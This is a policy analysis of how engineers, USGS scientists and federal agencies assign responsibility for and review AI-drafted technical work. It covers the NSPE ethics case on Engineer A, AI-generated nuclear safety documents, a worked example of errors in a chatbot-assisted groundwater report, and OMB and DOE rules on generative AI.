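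Many engineers protested that no large firm worked that way. The Board softened its position in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, which dealt with computer-aided drafting and design. It allowed engineers to seal plans they had not drawn, whether a colleague or a computer had helped produce them, if they had checked the plans "in some detail". The Board also warned that if the system had served engineers well before, they might for that reason adopt a solution they did not fully understand.

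Checking a design in detail is not always enough, though. In Case 16-2, a fire sprinkler contractor asked an expert engineer to review and seal a layout that the contractor had designed alone. The Board told the engineer to decline and start the design process himself, even though he was able to check the layout. NSPE's *Signing/Sealing Documents Following Company Reorganization* describes another case, in which technicians visited sites and took photographs with no engineer present. The Board allowed an engineer to certify the resulting evaluations after careful review. The outcomes most likely differed because the technicians had collected facts, while the contractor had already made the design decisions.

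### The facts of Case 24-02

The NSPE opinion *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns "Engineer A", an environmental engineer with several years of experience. A client wanted a report on an emerging organic contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A had observed for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure.

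Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and had relied on a mentor to review drafts. The mentor had just retired, so Engineer A used AI software to draft the report and an AI-assisted drafting tool to prepare the plans. The drafting tool was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it.

| | Report | Design documents |
|---|---|---|
| Material entered | Information from the client | Information from the client |
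| Engineer A's review | Thorough: checked key facts against journal articles and searched online for copied phrasing | Cursory, with some changes to suit the site |
| What the client found | Some need for minor edits; it read as if two people had written it | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required |
| Disclosure of AI use | None | None |
| The Board's conclusion | Partly ethical, partly unethical | Unethical, because Engineer A did not maintain responsible charge |

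### What the Board decided

The Board considered Engineer A competent in both jobs. It contrasted the case with an earlier one, 98-3, in which an engineer bought a CD-ROM that promised point-and-click highway design and then offered services in a field he didn't know. Engineer A knew groundwater, but was working "in a compromised manner" without the mentor.

This finding covers Engineer A's knowledge of the subject but not of the software. Engineer A did not fully understand either tool, and the Board did not treat that as a violation in itself. In 1990 the Board had been stricter, asking for enough training to be proficient with the software and aware of its limits. State rules can also require engineers to know personally what the people doing the work can do, and a similar requirement would be sensible for software. An agency relying only on the new opinion would get plenty of guidance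 on checking output but little on understanding the tool.

Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, which kept it under the engineer's direction and control. The Board compared this check to the one an engineer would give an intern's draft. But Engineer A relied on the tool for the plans without checking them comprehensively, and the errors could have endangered the public. In the Board's view, AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

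**Confidentiality.** Engineer A put the client's information into the AI software without permission. The Board considered this "tantamount to placing the Client's private information in the public domain" because the interface was open-source. That reasoning is shaky, because "open-source" describes the licence on the code. Someone can run an open-source model on an office computer without sending the data anywhere, and a closed commercial chatbot may well store what its users type. It is more useful for an agency with unpublished data to ask where the data goes and who can keep it. The client's information also went into the drafting tool, but the Board's conclusions list the breach only for the report.

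The Board called the use of AI in the report only partly ethical because of the breach of confidentiality and because nothing indicated that the report cited the technical literature it should have.

The opinion contradicts itself on disclosure. According to its discussion, AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents, which warranted disclosure under the ethics code's rule on giving credit. But the formal conclusion is that Engineer A had no obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it. Engineers should merely "consider" disclosure when AI plays a significant role. The conclusion presumably prevails, so an agency that wants disclosure would have to write its own rule.

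### How deep the review has to go

Engineer A was new to the software in both cases, so the Board's different verdicts depend on how thoroughly Engineer A reviewed the output. The Board judged this partly in hindsight, noting that the report contained no inaccuracies and inferring from the errors in the plans that the review had been poor. If the drafting tool had happened to produce correct plans, the client would have had nothing to complain about, but Engineer A would still have failed the test of responsible charge, which is about how the engineer works rather than how the work turns out.

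The documents also differed in ways the Board did not discuss. Much of the report consisted of facts gathered from elsewhere, which a reader can check against their sources one at a time. A design consists largely of decisions, such as the size of a pipe or the position of a shut-off valve. These may have no source to check against, so the engineer has to redo the calculation or test the drawing against the rules, and missing safety features are even harder to notice.

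The opinion is most practical where it returns to the intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the task, then challenge the recommendations, understand the results, and accept them only if they meet the engineer's own standards and the profession's. For Engineer A's plans, that might have meant:

- writing down the required flow rates, the site's constraints and every safety feature in the local rules before opening the tool;
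- recalculating the main sizes by hand or with established software;
- comparing dimensions from one sheet to the next;
- going through the list of safety features with the drawings alongside.

The last step would have caught the most serious error and would probably have taken an hour or two. All four steps together would use up much of the time the tool had saved, which seems reasonable for a design that an engineer must seal.

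State boards have been less specific about AI. An advisory from the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a tool that licensees may use and notes that neither the state's practice acts nor the board's rules directly ban it. Engineers therefore have to work out how thorough their review should be from the general definition of responsible charge.

### How far the rule reaches into government

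NSPE cannot revoke an engineer's licence. State boards can, but many federal engineers don't have one, because state laws commonly exempt federal employees doing federal work from licensing, and the government's hiring standard for engineers accepts a suitable degree in place of a licence. Private firms that design federal buildings generally still seal their drawings. For a NASA or Geological Survey engineer writing an internal report, responsible charge is usually a good professional model rather than a legal duty.

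The model does help an agency decide who can answer for what. An approving official who first sees a document when it is finished is in much the same position as the engineer with the sprinkler layout, and can't claim to have controlled the technical decisions. Someone closer to the work has to control those decisions, and the agency should know who that is before drafting starts.

### AI-drafted nuclear safety documents

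Idaho National Laboratory, which a contractor manages for the Department of Energy, is trying this kind of drafting in work where mistakes could be very serious. A reactor project needs a long document describing the facility, its hazards, possible accidents and the systems that protect against them. For a test reactor under the department's authority, the contractor prepares a documented safety analysis and the department approves it. A commercial reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

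In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would use a Microsoft tool to generate such reports. According to the announcement, the tool would assemble documents "for subsequent human verification" but would not perform analyses. Its output is therefore closer to Engineer A's report than to the plans. However, it may be hard to keep assembling documents separate from performing analyses. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) lists "accident analyses" among the repetitive tasks that the tool can automate, though this presumably means writing up calculations that engineers have already done.

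Their paper is a plan for testing the tool, with no results yet. The tool will write a preliminary safety analysis for a reactor test facility in Idaho that already has an approved one. The evaluation team will check the draft for invented facts, inconsistent units and missing material, and will generate sections more than once to see whether the content stays the same. Nuclear safety analysts who had no part in the approved version will then score the draft against it. A later round will use a different template, and department staff will conduct a mock review under the criteria for real submissions.

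This is a much better test than most AI tools in government get, because it has independent reviewers and an approved document to compare with. Its one weakness is that the team will use the approved analysis, and the people who wrote it, to identify the right sources for each section. Nobody will have that list for a new reactor, so the test could miss errors that come from leaving a source out.

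The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that, in a separate demonstration, Everstar's tool Gordian had turned a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of an NRC licence application. This took a day, compared with the four to six weeks a team typically needs. An expert then checked the output and found that it showed "quality, rigor, and depth".

Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) also reported that the expert considered the text about as good as a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version, and that the tool had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's coolant normally runs between 700 and 750 degrees and must never exceed 850. If a draft gave 850 as the top of the normal range, a citation check would find nothing wrong, because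 the number does appear in the source. An engineer who understood the reactor would notice the error at once if she read that line carefully.

At ten minutes a page, reading 208 pages with that much care would take about 35 hours. The announcement does not mention how long the expert spent. It quotes a saving of up to 50% in drafting and regulatory review time from "a recent study" by the National Reactor Innovation Center. This matches the figure in Sinha Roy and colleagues' paper, which was a hope for the planned system and not a measurement.

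Before drafting began, specialists wrote instructions that limited the tool to claims it could cite and specified what each section needed. This is what the ethics board meant by setting guidelines and constraints, and it supports the case for responsible charge more strongly than a later review alone would. The department now plans a "reviewing agent", a second AI tool that will compare drafts with NRC guidance and assess whether they are ready to submit. It could be a useful extra check, but an engineer who let it replace her own reading would repeat Engineer A's mistake.

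No applicant had to sign the 208 pages, because they were a proof of concept. NRC regulations require the applicant or an authorized officer to sign a real application under oath or affirmation, and the information in it must be complete and accurate in all material respects. Using AI changes neither duty. But the officer may rely on other people's work when signing, so the signature is more like an approving official's than an engineer's seal. It doesn't guarantee that any one engineer controlled the draft.

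### What the nuclear regulator has said

A review published in October 2024 examined the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, listed eight categories of possible gaps, including critical software and autonomous operation. They mostly concern AI inside a plant, and none deals directly with AI that drafts the application. Dennis did acknowledge in his slides that, without guidance, both applicants and evaluators find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete.

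At the same NRC workshop, Idaho's engineers proposed in their part of Lacich's slides, *AI For Permitting*, that laboratory experts imitate the questions regulators would ask and that the team measure the tool's error rates. An error rate would be especially valuable because a reviewer could use it to estimate how many mistakes to expect in 208 pages.

In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets commercial applicants reuse data from the Energy Department's reactor demonstrations. Responding to critics, the agency wrote that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. It is less certain that the agency has the staff for such reviews. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that it had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", the reviewers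 most likely to spot a safety limit in the wrong place.

The agency also wants AI to help those who remain. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported that the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, hopes technical reviewers will find relevant information faster without any loss of quality or independence. But if applicants and reviewers come to depend on similar models, the reviewer's model could repeat a mistake made by the applicant's, such as confusing a limit with an operating range.

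## How the US Geological Survey reviews science and AI-assisted reports

The US Geological Survey (USGS), an Interior Department bureau that studies water, minerals, earthquakes and wildlife, divides the checking of a report among half a dozen or more people. Each vouches for something different, so an AI error can get through even when everyone follows the rules. When an engineer seals a design, by contrast, one person both controls it and is responsible for it.

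USGS has reviewed its scientists' work since its creation in 1879 and has had a written peer review policy since 1959. According to USGS's *History of U.S. Geological Survey scientific peer review and approval, 1879–2019* (2020), practices differed between units until 2006, when the bureau introduced common rules called Fundamental Science Practices. These rules apply to all science the bureau releases to the public.

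### Review and approval before generative AI

Most of the rules are in numbered chapters of the bureau's Survey Manual. Under USGS's *502.10* (2025), which renewed a chapter from February 2022, authorship gives credit and assigns responsibility. The senior author must ensure that every required review and approval takes place. Before the research begins, experts review the work plan and someone above the project chief approves it, according to USGS's *FSP FAQs*.

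At least two qualified people then review the manuscript. USGS's *502.3* (2016), the peer review chapter in force when ChatGPT appeared, required reviewers from outside the project with no stake in the outcome. They evaluate the research design, data collection, and methods, and check whether the conclusions follow from the analysis. For an article in an outside journal, the journal can provide one of the two reviews.

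Authors must answer the reviewers' comments in writing, a step the bureau calls reconciliation. They can presumably reject a suggestion if they explain why. The approving official receives the original comments along with the answers, so an author cannot hide an awkward comment.

A manuscript goes through four approvals, and USGS's *502.4* (2024) defines what each one covers. That edition replaced a 2016 chapter and has no separate rules for AI.

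| Approval | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Supervisor, before peer review | The manuscript is complete and ready for independent, qualified reviewers; the data and software behind it have had their own reviews or will get them |
| Supervisor, after the reviews | The author has answered all pertinent comments in writing, and the documents are in the bureau's tracking system |
| Science center director | The work meets overall standards of scientific quality |
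| Bureau approving official | All required reviews took place, the place of publication is suitable, and the product complies with policy; the bureau stands behind it |

Nobody on this list certifies that every statement in the report is true. The later approvals depend on the earlier reviews, and the final approval mostly confirms that those reviews happened.

Who gives final approval depends on the content. Under USGS's *205.18* (2011), only an approving official in the Office of Science Quality and Integrity, outside the author's science center, can approve new research and interpretation. The center's director can approve data without interpretation and material based on earlier publications. Under USGS's *Levels of Delegated Bureau Approval Authority*, the director can also approve software.

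The bureau's Director has no say over individual reports and so cannot block, for example, a report on a mine. The 2011 chapter gave the Director ultimate authority, but the 2024 chapter permanently delegates it to the approving officials because the Director is a political appointee. The Director can still answer to Congress for how the bureau reviews its science.

USGS replaced its peer review chapter in July 2026. Under the new chapter, *502.3* (2026), reviewers should verify that results are reproducible and that conclusions avoid "extrapolation beyond the assumptions and scope of the research". They typically also consider uncertainty and potential sources of error. A reviewer with these instructions might have helped the engineers who used Crater. The new chapter does not mention AI either.

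### The rules for authors who use AI

USGS scientists may use generative AI to find and analyze data, correct grammar and automate tasks, according to USGS's *What is generative artificial intelligence (AI)*. Under a separate USGS guide on disclosure, no AI tool can be an author, and the human authors must review and verify all AI-assisted output. They must also disclose the tool, its version, the date, and the purpose and extent of its use.

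Verification must be done by publication, so an author could send two peer reviewers a literature review she hadn't checked and still comply by checking it later. It would make more sense to require the check before peer review, so reviewers could spend their time on the science.

The guide leaves "all responsibility for content and accuracy" with the human authors. Read literally, this excludes supervisors, although the Survey Manual gives them initial responsibility for the quality of their staff's work. The wording is probably meant only to rule out blaming the software.

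Scientific journals also bar AI authors, mainly because authors have duties after the writing is finished. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* makes each author accountable for ensuring that questions about the work's accuracy or integrity are properly investigated. Each author must also be able to approve the final version and agree to its submission. If a reader reports after publication that a map shows a well in the wrong place, an editor can insist that the hydrologist who wrote the paper check her field notes, but can't hold a chatbot to the same duty.

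The Geological Society of London gives a different reason in Geoscientist's *AI in publishing*, which is that AI does not replicate human thought or critical thinking. This reason seems weaker because it depends on what the software can do, and that keeps improving. The accountability argument would still apply to a model that reasoned better than any hydrologist. The Society also cites the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors. *Use of generative AI tools*, the policy of the Danish geological journal GEUS Bulletin, cites the committee too and follows the European Association of Science Editors.

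USGS also restricts AI-generated images and the use of AI in peer review. In the guide's model statement for images, authors confirm that a figure complies with the law, including intellectual property and privacy rights, and accept sole responsibility for its accuracy. Accuracy is a concern in geology because an image generator asked for a cross-section of an aquifer could draw a layer of clay where no borehole has found any.

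The clearest problem with using chatbots in peer review is confidentiality. Reviewers promise not to disclose a manuscript's results before publication, and pasting the text into a public chatbot could break that promise. A secure chatbot would solve this problem, but forwarding its comments would still not count as peer review, which USGS defines as scrutiny by qualified colleagues.

### Why a chatbot needs disclosure and a scientific model needs documentation

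USGS used machine learning for decades before chatbots arrived. It does not require a disclosure statement for models built for a specific scientific task, such as neural networks and random forests, as long as authors follow its rules for models and data. Those rules include describing and citing the technique in the publication or data release.

Readers can learn far more from that documentation than from a disclosure of AI use. Suppose a hydrologist trains a random forest on arsenic measurements from 1,600 wells and tests it on another 400. Her report can describe the wells, the settings and the size of the errors so that another scientist can repeat the work, and a statement that she used AI would add nothing to that description.

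She could not write the same account of a commercial chatbot. She doesn't know what text the vendor trained it on, and nobody may have measured how well it summarizes papers about arsenic. The chatbot can also affect a report in many small places without leaving a trace. Disclosure at least helps reviewers know where to look, especially if authors follow the guide and describe AI-assisted coding and analysis in the methods section, and help with writing or images in the acknowledgments.

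Some uses fall under both headings. If the hydrologist has a language model sort 5,000 handwritten drilling records by rock type, she is using it as a scientific instrument. She should then disclose its use and test it, perhaps by classifying 200 of the records herself and reporting how often her classifications match the model's.

USGS goes further on disclosure than the engineers' ethics board, which left it largely to the contract. But an author can copy the USGS model statements without doing the checks they describe. The one for literature summaries ends with "All citations were verified to be accurate to the original source." Using it still commits the author to a specific claim, which would be harder to excuse if false than a vague one. The author also can't warn readers that an AI-assisted report may contain mistakes, because USGS bans statements suggesting that a product falls short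 of its scientific standards.

### An invented groundwater report

Suppose a USGS hydrologist is studying nitrate, a common pollutant from fertilizer, in a shallow aquifer under farmland. She has samples from ten wells in 2005 and again in 2025. A chatbot writes the code that averages the measurements and condenses 45 studies into a literature review. The draft contains five mistakes:

- the code drops any measurement that the laboratory reported only as "less than" some value;
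- one of the 45 studies does not exist;
- another study found falling nitrate in the shallowest wells only, but the draft applies its finding to the whole aquifer;
- a recent study that found no decline is missing;
- the aquifer's name is out of date.

The coding mistake does the most damage. In 2005 the laboratory could not measure nitrate below 1 milligram per litre, but by 2025 it could measure down to 0.1. Suppose six wells had 5 milligrams per litre in both years and the other four had 0.5. In 2005 the laboratory reported the four cleaner wells as "<1", so the code dropped them and the average was 5.0. In 2025 all ten wells had numbers, and the average was 3.2. The report therefore shows a 36% fall in nitrate, although the water has not changed.

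The author could quickly expose the invented study by searching for each title. To find the overstated one, she would have to open the studies, and checking all 45 at 15 minutes each would take about 11 hours. The code runs without an error message, and if she tests it by working out one of the six more polluted wells by hand, the numbers will agree. She would see the problem only if she picked a well marked "<1". Nothing in the draft would point her to the missing study.

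Her supervisor reads for organization and completeness and would probably miss all five mistakes, unless he knows the aquifer. The data reviewer would find no problem with the measurements, because the laboratory's "<1" is correct and the mistake comes later.

At USGS, the author, her supervisor and the center director decide whether to release code as a software product or just describe the method in the manuscript or the data release. That decision determines whether anyone reviews the code. A reviewer of released code would have a good chance of noticing the line that drops the low values. Reviewers who see only a description will read that the authors averaged the nitrate concentrations for each year, which sounds reasonable. Releasing the code seems the better default when a chatbot wrote it. Berkeley Lab's *Generative AI Tools in Research* also recommends logging any processing done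 with generative AI, so that others can reproduce it. Here, the log would show whether the hydrologist ever told the chatbot about the "<1" values.

Peer review is the best chance of catching the false decline. A specialist might well ask how the authors handled values below the detection limit, a familiar problem in water chemistry. She might also wonder why nitrate fell if farmers were using as much fertilizer as before. Peer reviewers are also the people most likely to know of the missing study.

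The reviewers are less likely to find the invented study. The chapter's list of things to evaluate does not include the references, and fake citations have passed peer review elsewhere. If two reviewers each looked up five of the 45 studies at random, the chance that at least one would pick the fake would be 1 − (40/45)², or about 21%.

USGS review will almost certainly remove the outdated name, which is the least harmful of the five mistakes and the one the process catches most reliably. The agency's *Fundamental Science Practices Frequently Asked Questions* requires a names review for any product with technical geologic or hydrologic names, including those in tables, captions and appendices.

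An editor usually reads the manuscript after peer review and would discover that a cited study did not exist if they looked up each reference to complete its details. But USGS requires this editorial review only for its own publications, so the hydrologist can skip it if she sends her article to a journal.

The official who gives final approval receives the original and revised manuscripts, the reviewers' and editor's comments, and the author's answers. According to USGS's *FSP FAQs*, a report can be returned because of an unsuitable reviewer, incomplete reconciliation of the comments, or advocacy in the text. Approval took an average of six business days in fiscal year 2017. The required documents do not include the hydrologist's prompts or the chatbot's output. If no reviewer has asked about the low values, the package will look complete, and the official will have little reason to suspect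 the trend.

USGS claims too much when it says that following its practices "ensures" that all its scientific information, including AI-generated output, is reliable and accurate. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the U.S. Geological Survey* is more cautious and acknowledges that traditional quality control may be insufficient for generative AI. The strategy recommends a strong culture of human responsibility for AI output and active monitoring for errors, and raises the idea of checklists for peer reviewers.

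People made all five of these mistakes long before chatbots, and two independent reviewers are still a better safeguard than most government documents get. But the process relies on an author who knows the report better than its reviewers do. A hydrologist who writes her own code has to decide how to handle the first "<1" she reaches. If she reads the 45 studies herself, she is likely to remember which wells each one covered. If a chatbot writes the code and reads the studies, she may know little more about the report than her reviewers do, and they have no way to tell.

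### The Interior Department's policy

USGS staff must also follow the Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, which two senior technology officials signed on 18 February 2026. It covers all employees and contractors who use generative AI for official work, and it requires a person to review any output included in an official document.

The department treats unfinished internal material as sensitive and allows it only in tools it has approved. Staff may use public chatbots for other material. The groundwater hydrologist could therefore ask a public chatbot about published studies but could not give it her unpublished manuscript.

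The department attributes invented output to gaps in what a model has learned. That explains well why a model might cite a study that doesn't exist, but not why it might overstate a real one, since it may have been given the whole paper. Staff who take the explanation literally might trust a summary too much because they supplied the source.

The department warns that settings that make an AI tool's answers more consistent do not guarantee that those answers are reliable. For example, a chatbot could make the same mistake every time, such as leaving out low nitrate values.

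To limit bias, the department advises reviewing output critically, writing prompts carefully and supplying reliable sources. This advice is sensible but hard to follow because, as the department says, biases are hard to detect. If a summary leans toward heavily studied aquifers, a reader who doesn't know the literature has nothing to compare it with.

The department's citation advice covers more content than the bureau's but calls for less detail. It applies to official content that AI generated or significantly influenced, including documents for internal discussion. Its sample citation gives only the tool, month and year, so the reader of an internal memo would know that a chatbot had helped, but not whether it had corrected the punctuation or supplied the argument.

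The public may also be able to request prompts and output under the Freedom of Information Act, so the department suggests keeping records of AI use as a best practice. For the nitrate report, a saved conversation could be the only evidence of how the low values disappeared.

Training is the weakest part. The department makes every employee responsible for understanding how to use these tools safely, which is close to what Salvagnini told NASA's staff. But it only "highly" encourages them to take regular training, and recommends educational material on the internet as well as its own courses. Bureau administrators are responsible for ensuring that staff are trained, but the department sets no minimum. A hydrologist could therefore use a chatbot for a year without anyone checking whether she knew it could make things up. The department also proposes exploring rewards for staff who accept risk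 responsibly, in order to speed up the use of AI, but proposes none for those who catch mistakes.

### Asking the model for its references

The department suggests detecting or reducing hallucinations by asking the model for the references it used, giving it enough context, and checking its answers against independent sources. Asking for references works best with a tool that links to the pages it has opened, because the model may otherwise invent the references too. ASHS's *Generative AI and the use of AI-assisted Tools and Technologies*, the policy of an American horticultural society's journals, warns authors about references that do not exist.

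Asking the chatbot for references can still be useful if the hydrologist treats them as leads to check. Suppose she asks for a source for its claim that nitrate is falling across the region. If she can't find the cited paper, she knows the reference is no good, though the claim might still be true. If the paper exists, she has to read enough of it to see whether it supports the claim. Without these checks, asking for references could leave her worse off, because a citation makes a claim look better supported.

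The advice to check independent sources makes up for most of this, but the department does not explain what counts as independent. A second chatbot may have been trained on much the same text. A real paper suggested by the first chatbot is better evidence, but a search that starts from the chatbot's suggestions may miss studies with contrary findings. The hydrologist would do better to search the bureau's own publications database for the aquifer under both its old and current names. That takes a few minutes and could turn up the recent study that found no decline.

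## Federal rules on what officials must know

Interior's policy is part of a larger set of federal rules, most of which come from OMB. On 3 April 2025, OMB director Russell Vought told every agency to develop a policy on generative AI within 270 days. His memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), is usually called M-25-21. The Department of Energy approved its policy on the last permitted day, 29 December, and Interior signed its own seven weeks later.

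These rules make the user responsible for each AI output that goes into a work product, and a second official responsible for accepting the risk of using the tool for that kind of work. They set out the second official's paperwork in some detail, at least for the most serious uses, but are much vaguer about what the user has to know.

### Who accepts the risk

Under M-25-21, agencies must enable "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" to assess, reduce and accept the risks of AI. Accepting a risk means deciding that a tool is good enough for a particular use despite the errors it will still make. OMB encourages agencies to give this job to whoever answers for the outcome of the work. For flood maps, that would be the head of the mapping program rather than someone in the IT department. The program head would know what harm a wrong map could do but might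 not know how a language model fails. The memorandum requires officials to be trained but doesn't specify what the training should cover.

A separate official decides whether a computer system is secure enough to operate. M-25-21 separates the two decisions, but staff who hear that a chatbot is "approved" can easily confuse them. Security approval is a reason to trust the chatbot with a confidential draft, but it does not show that the chatbot can summarize the draft correctly.

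At the Commerce Department, whose bureaus include the National Weather Service's parent agency, only the chief information officer may approve an AI use, according to *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Epley, 2025). Brian Epley held that post and was also the chief AI officer. Everyone at Commerce therefore knows whose approval counts. But one person can't know much about every tool in a dozen bureaus, from the Census Bureau to the patent office, so his approval presumably depends on what the bureaus tell him.

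### What makes a use high-impact

The strictest duties apply only to high-impact AI. M-25-21 lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. Several of these categories matter to science agencies, including work with hazardous chemicals and the design or testing of equipment that would endanger people if it failed. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. A use does not stop being high-impact just because a human checks the AI's output.

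For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, if necessary by sending it queries and studying the answers;
- write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects;
- monitor performance afterwards, including changes in the tool or in how people use it;
- train and assess the operators periodically, on that particular system;
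- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- offer affected people a human review or appeal where appropriate, and give users and the public a way to comment.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign, so that any doubts about the tool reach the person with authority in writing.

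Most work products in this reference fall outside these rules, because a literature review or a first draft is rarely a principal basis for a decision. For people these rules don't cover, M-25-21 calls only for "foundational knowledge of how to use AI responsibly". It also encourages agencies, where practicable, to document the known capabilities and limitations of the AI they buy.

Whether a use of AI is high-impact therefore depends largely on what "principal basis" means. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, offered a test for hiring decisions in a memorandum of 27 August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally does not consider AI output a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. If the official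 ratifies the output without looking at the underlying record, the use is high-impact.

That distinction is sensible and would work for science too. A toxicologist is relying on the AI if they read only its summary of the studies, but on the studies if they read those as well. However, an agency must classify a use in advance, so it has to predict how carefully people will read. If it predicts careful reading, it is no longer required to do the training and monitoring that might have kept people careful.

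### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place for their high-impact uses or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* drew on inquiries to 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, after retiring four others or moving them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory listed monitoring as still in development and the independent review as incomplete. Five departments had neither published updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. They included Commerce and Health and Human Services, the parent departments of the Weather Service and the Food and Drug Administration.

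The Department of Energy met the deadline partly by reclassifying the two deployed uses it had listed as high-impact, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In April it changed both to "not high-impact", after which the strictest rules apparently applied to nothing the department had in operation. The change may well have been correct, since an assistant that drafts e-mails rarely determines anyone's safety. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

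Another entry, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches old documents for lessons learned, is puzzling. The department listed the tool as not high-impact but also reported a waiver from independent review, though uses that aren't high-impact don't need one.

FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* covers a third case, a tool that the inventory described as providing information about incidents around nuclear security sites "in place of a large team". The entry should have explained how the department limits the risks, but it didn't. OMB presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services is high-impact, but only if the AI is a principal basis for action, and the entry doesn't specify whether this tool is.

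### What vendors have to disclose

Officials can get some of what they need to know about a language model only from the company that built it. In a second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 11 December 2025), Vought (2025) told agencies what to ask for when they buy a model. The memorandum carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires purchased models to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete.

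Agencies must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which often summarizes the training, the known risks and the scores on standard tests;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report output that violates the two principles.

They may also ask for optional information, which a scientist would probably find more useful. This includes the model's accuracy on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones, its instructions for handling contradictory evidence, and features that make it cite its sources. A reseller may also have to disclose any changes it made to the developer's model.

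A hydrologist can't learn from any of this how often the model misreads a drilling record. Agencies have to learn enough to judge whether a model meets the two principles, which is a different question from whether it suits a task. A good score on general science questions is weak evidence that a model reads drilling records accurately. The memorandum also acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller may get less information, depending on how willing the developer is to cooperate. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to amend only "to the extent practicable". The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

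Vought claims that agencies that comply with this and earlier directives "will ensure that humans are accountable" for decisions involving language models. A model card can help an official make an informed decision only if she reads it, and M-26-04 does not require agencies to give the card to the people who use the model.

In *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05*, dated 8 May 2026, the Department of Energy told its purchasing staff how to apply the memorandum. The letter came about two months after OMB's deadline for updating purchasing policies. The department's staff may need to read several cards because Joulix, its in-house AI suite, offers models from both Anthropic and Google, with OpenAI's to follow, according to FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity as its AI portfolio expands*. Those models have different weaknesses, so staff can't assume that what they learned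 to watch for in one applies to another.

### The Department of Energy's policy

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (P 203.1, 2025) gives users "ultimate responsibility" for the accuracy, completeness and appropriateness of any AI output they use or rely on. Completeness is the most demanding of these because it makes users responsible for what the tool left out.

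Users must check output to a degree "commensurate with the risks and intended use". They must verify facts and logic, confirm that the output fits its context, and look for hallucinations. The policy's term for these is "validation checks", though in this reference's terms they are mostly verification. An informal e-mail might need only a quick read, while a figure that will guide spending should be traceable to its source. But the policy has no scale like NASA's grid of consequence and influence, so each user decides how much checking is enough.

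The policy has only a few requirements for what users must know beforehand. They must be aware that output can be inaccurate, biased or false, and they must respect restrictions on the data each tool may receive. When an analysis needs current information, they must also consider the model's training cut-off date. This is the only specific model property that the policy requires users to consider, and checking it would have helped the geologist whose chatbot had no information about last year's sampling campaign.

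The department promised to set mandatory training requirements within six months, by 29 June 2026, for everyone who uses generative AI. The training was to cover hallucinations, bias, data security and the tools' limitations. As of early October 2026, the department does not appear to have published the requirements, though it may have issued them internally. Either way, users became responsible for their output at least several months before they could have had the required training.

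In the meantime, they can use OPM's *Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Federal Workforce*, the most practical of the federal documents. It tells staff to check AI summaries for missing essential details and for material that was never in the source, and to check AI-generated code for calls to software packages that do not exist. But it is only advice, and it still refers to an executive order on AI training that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

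The department's chief AI officer must approve high-impact uses of AI before deployment, even when staff want to use an already approved tool for a new high-impact purpose. This is a good rule because a tool that drafts newsletters well may read pressure gauges badly. The policy also directs leaders to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risk, but does not specify whether the chief AI officer takes over that risk by approving a use or only confirms that the paperwork is complete.

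### AI in the national laboratories

P 203.1 does not apply to generative AI used in basic or applied research. The Department of Energy's original text, from December 2025, made an exception for research meant to develop particular AI applications, such as the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's AI program for science, so the policy still covered that work. A month later the department deleted the exception, which it labelled an administrative change, and all research is now exempt. OMB's M-25-21 also exempts research, but not work on AI applications for agency use, and the department cannot release such projects from OMB's rules by editing its own policy.

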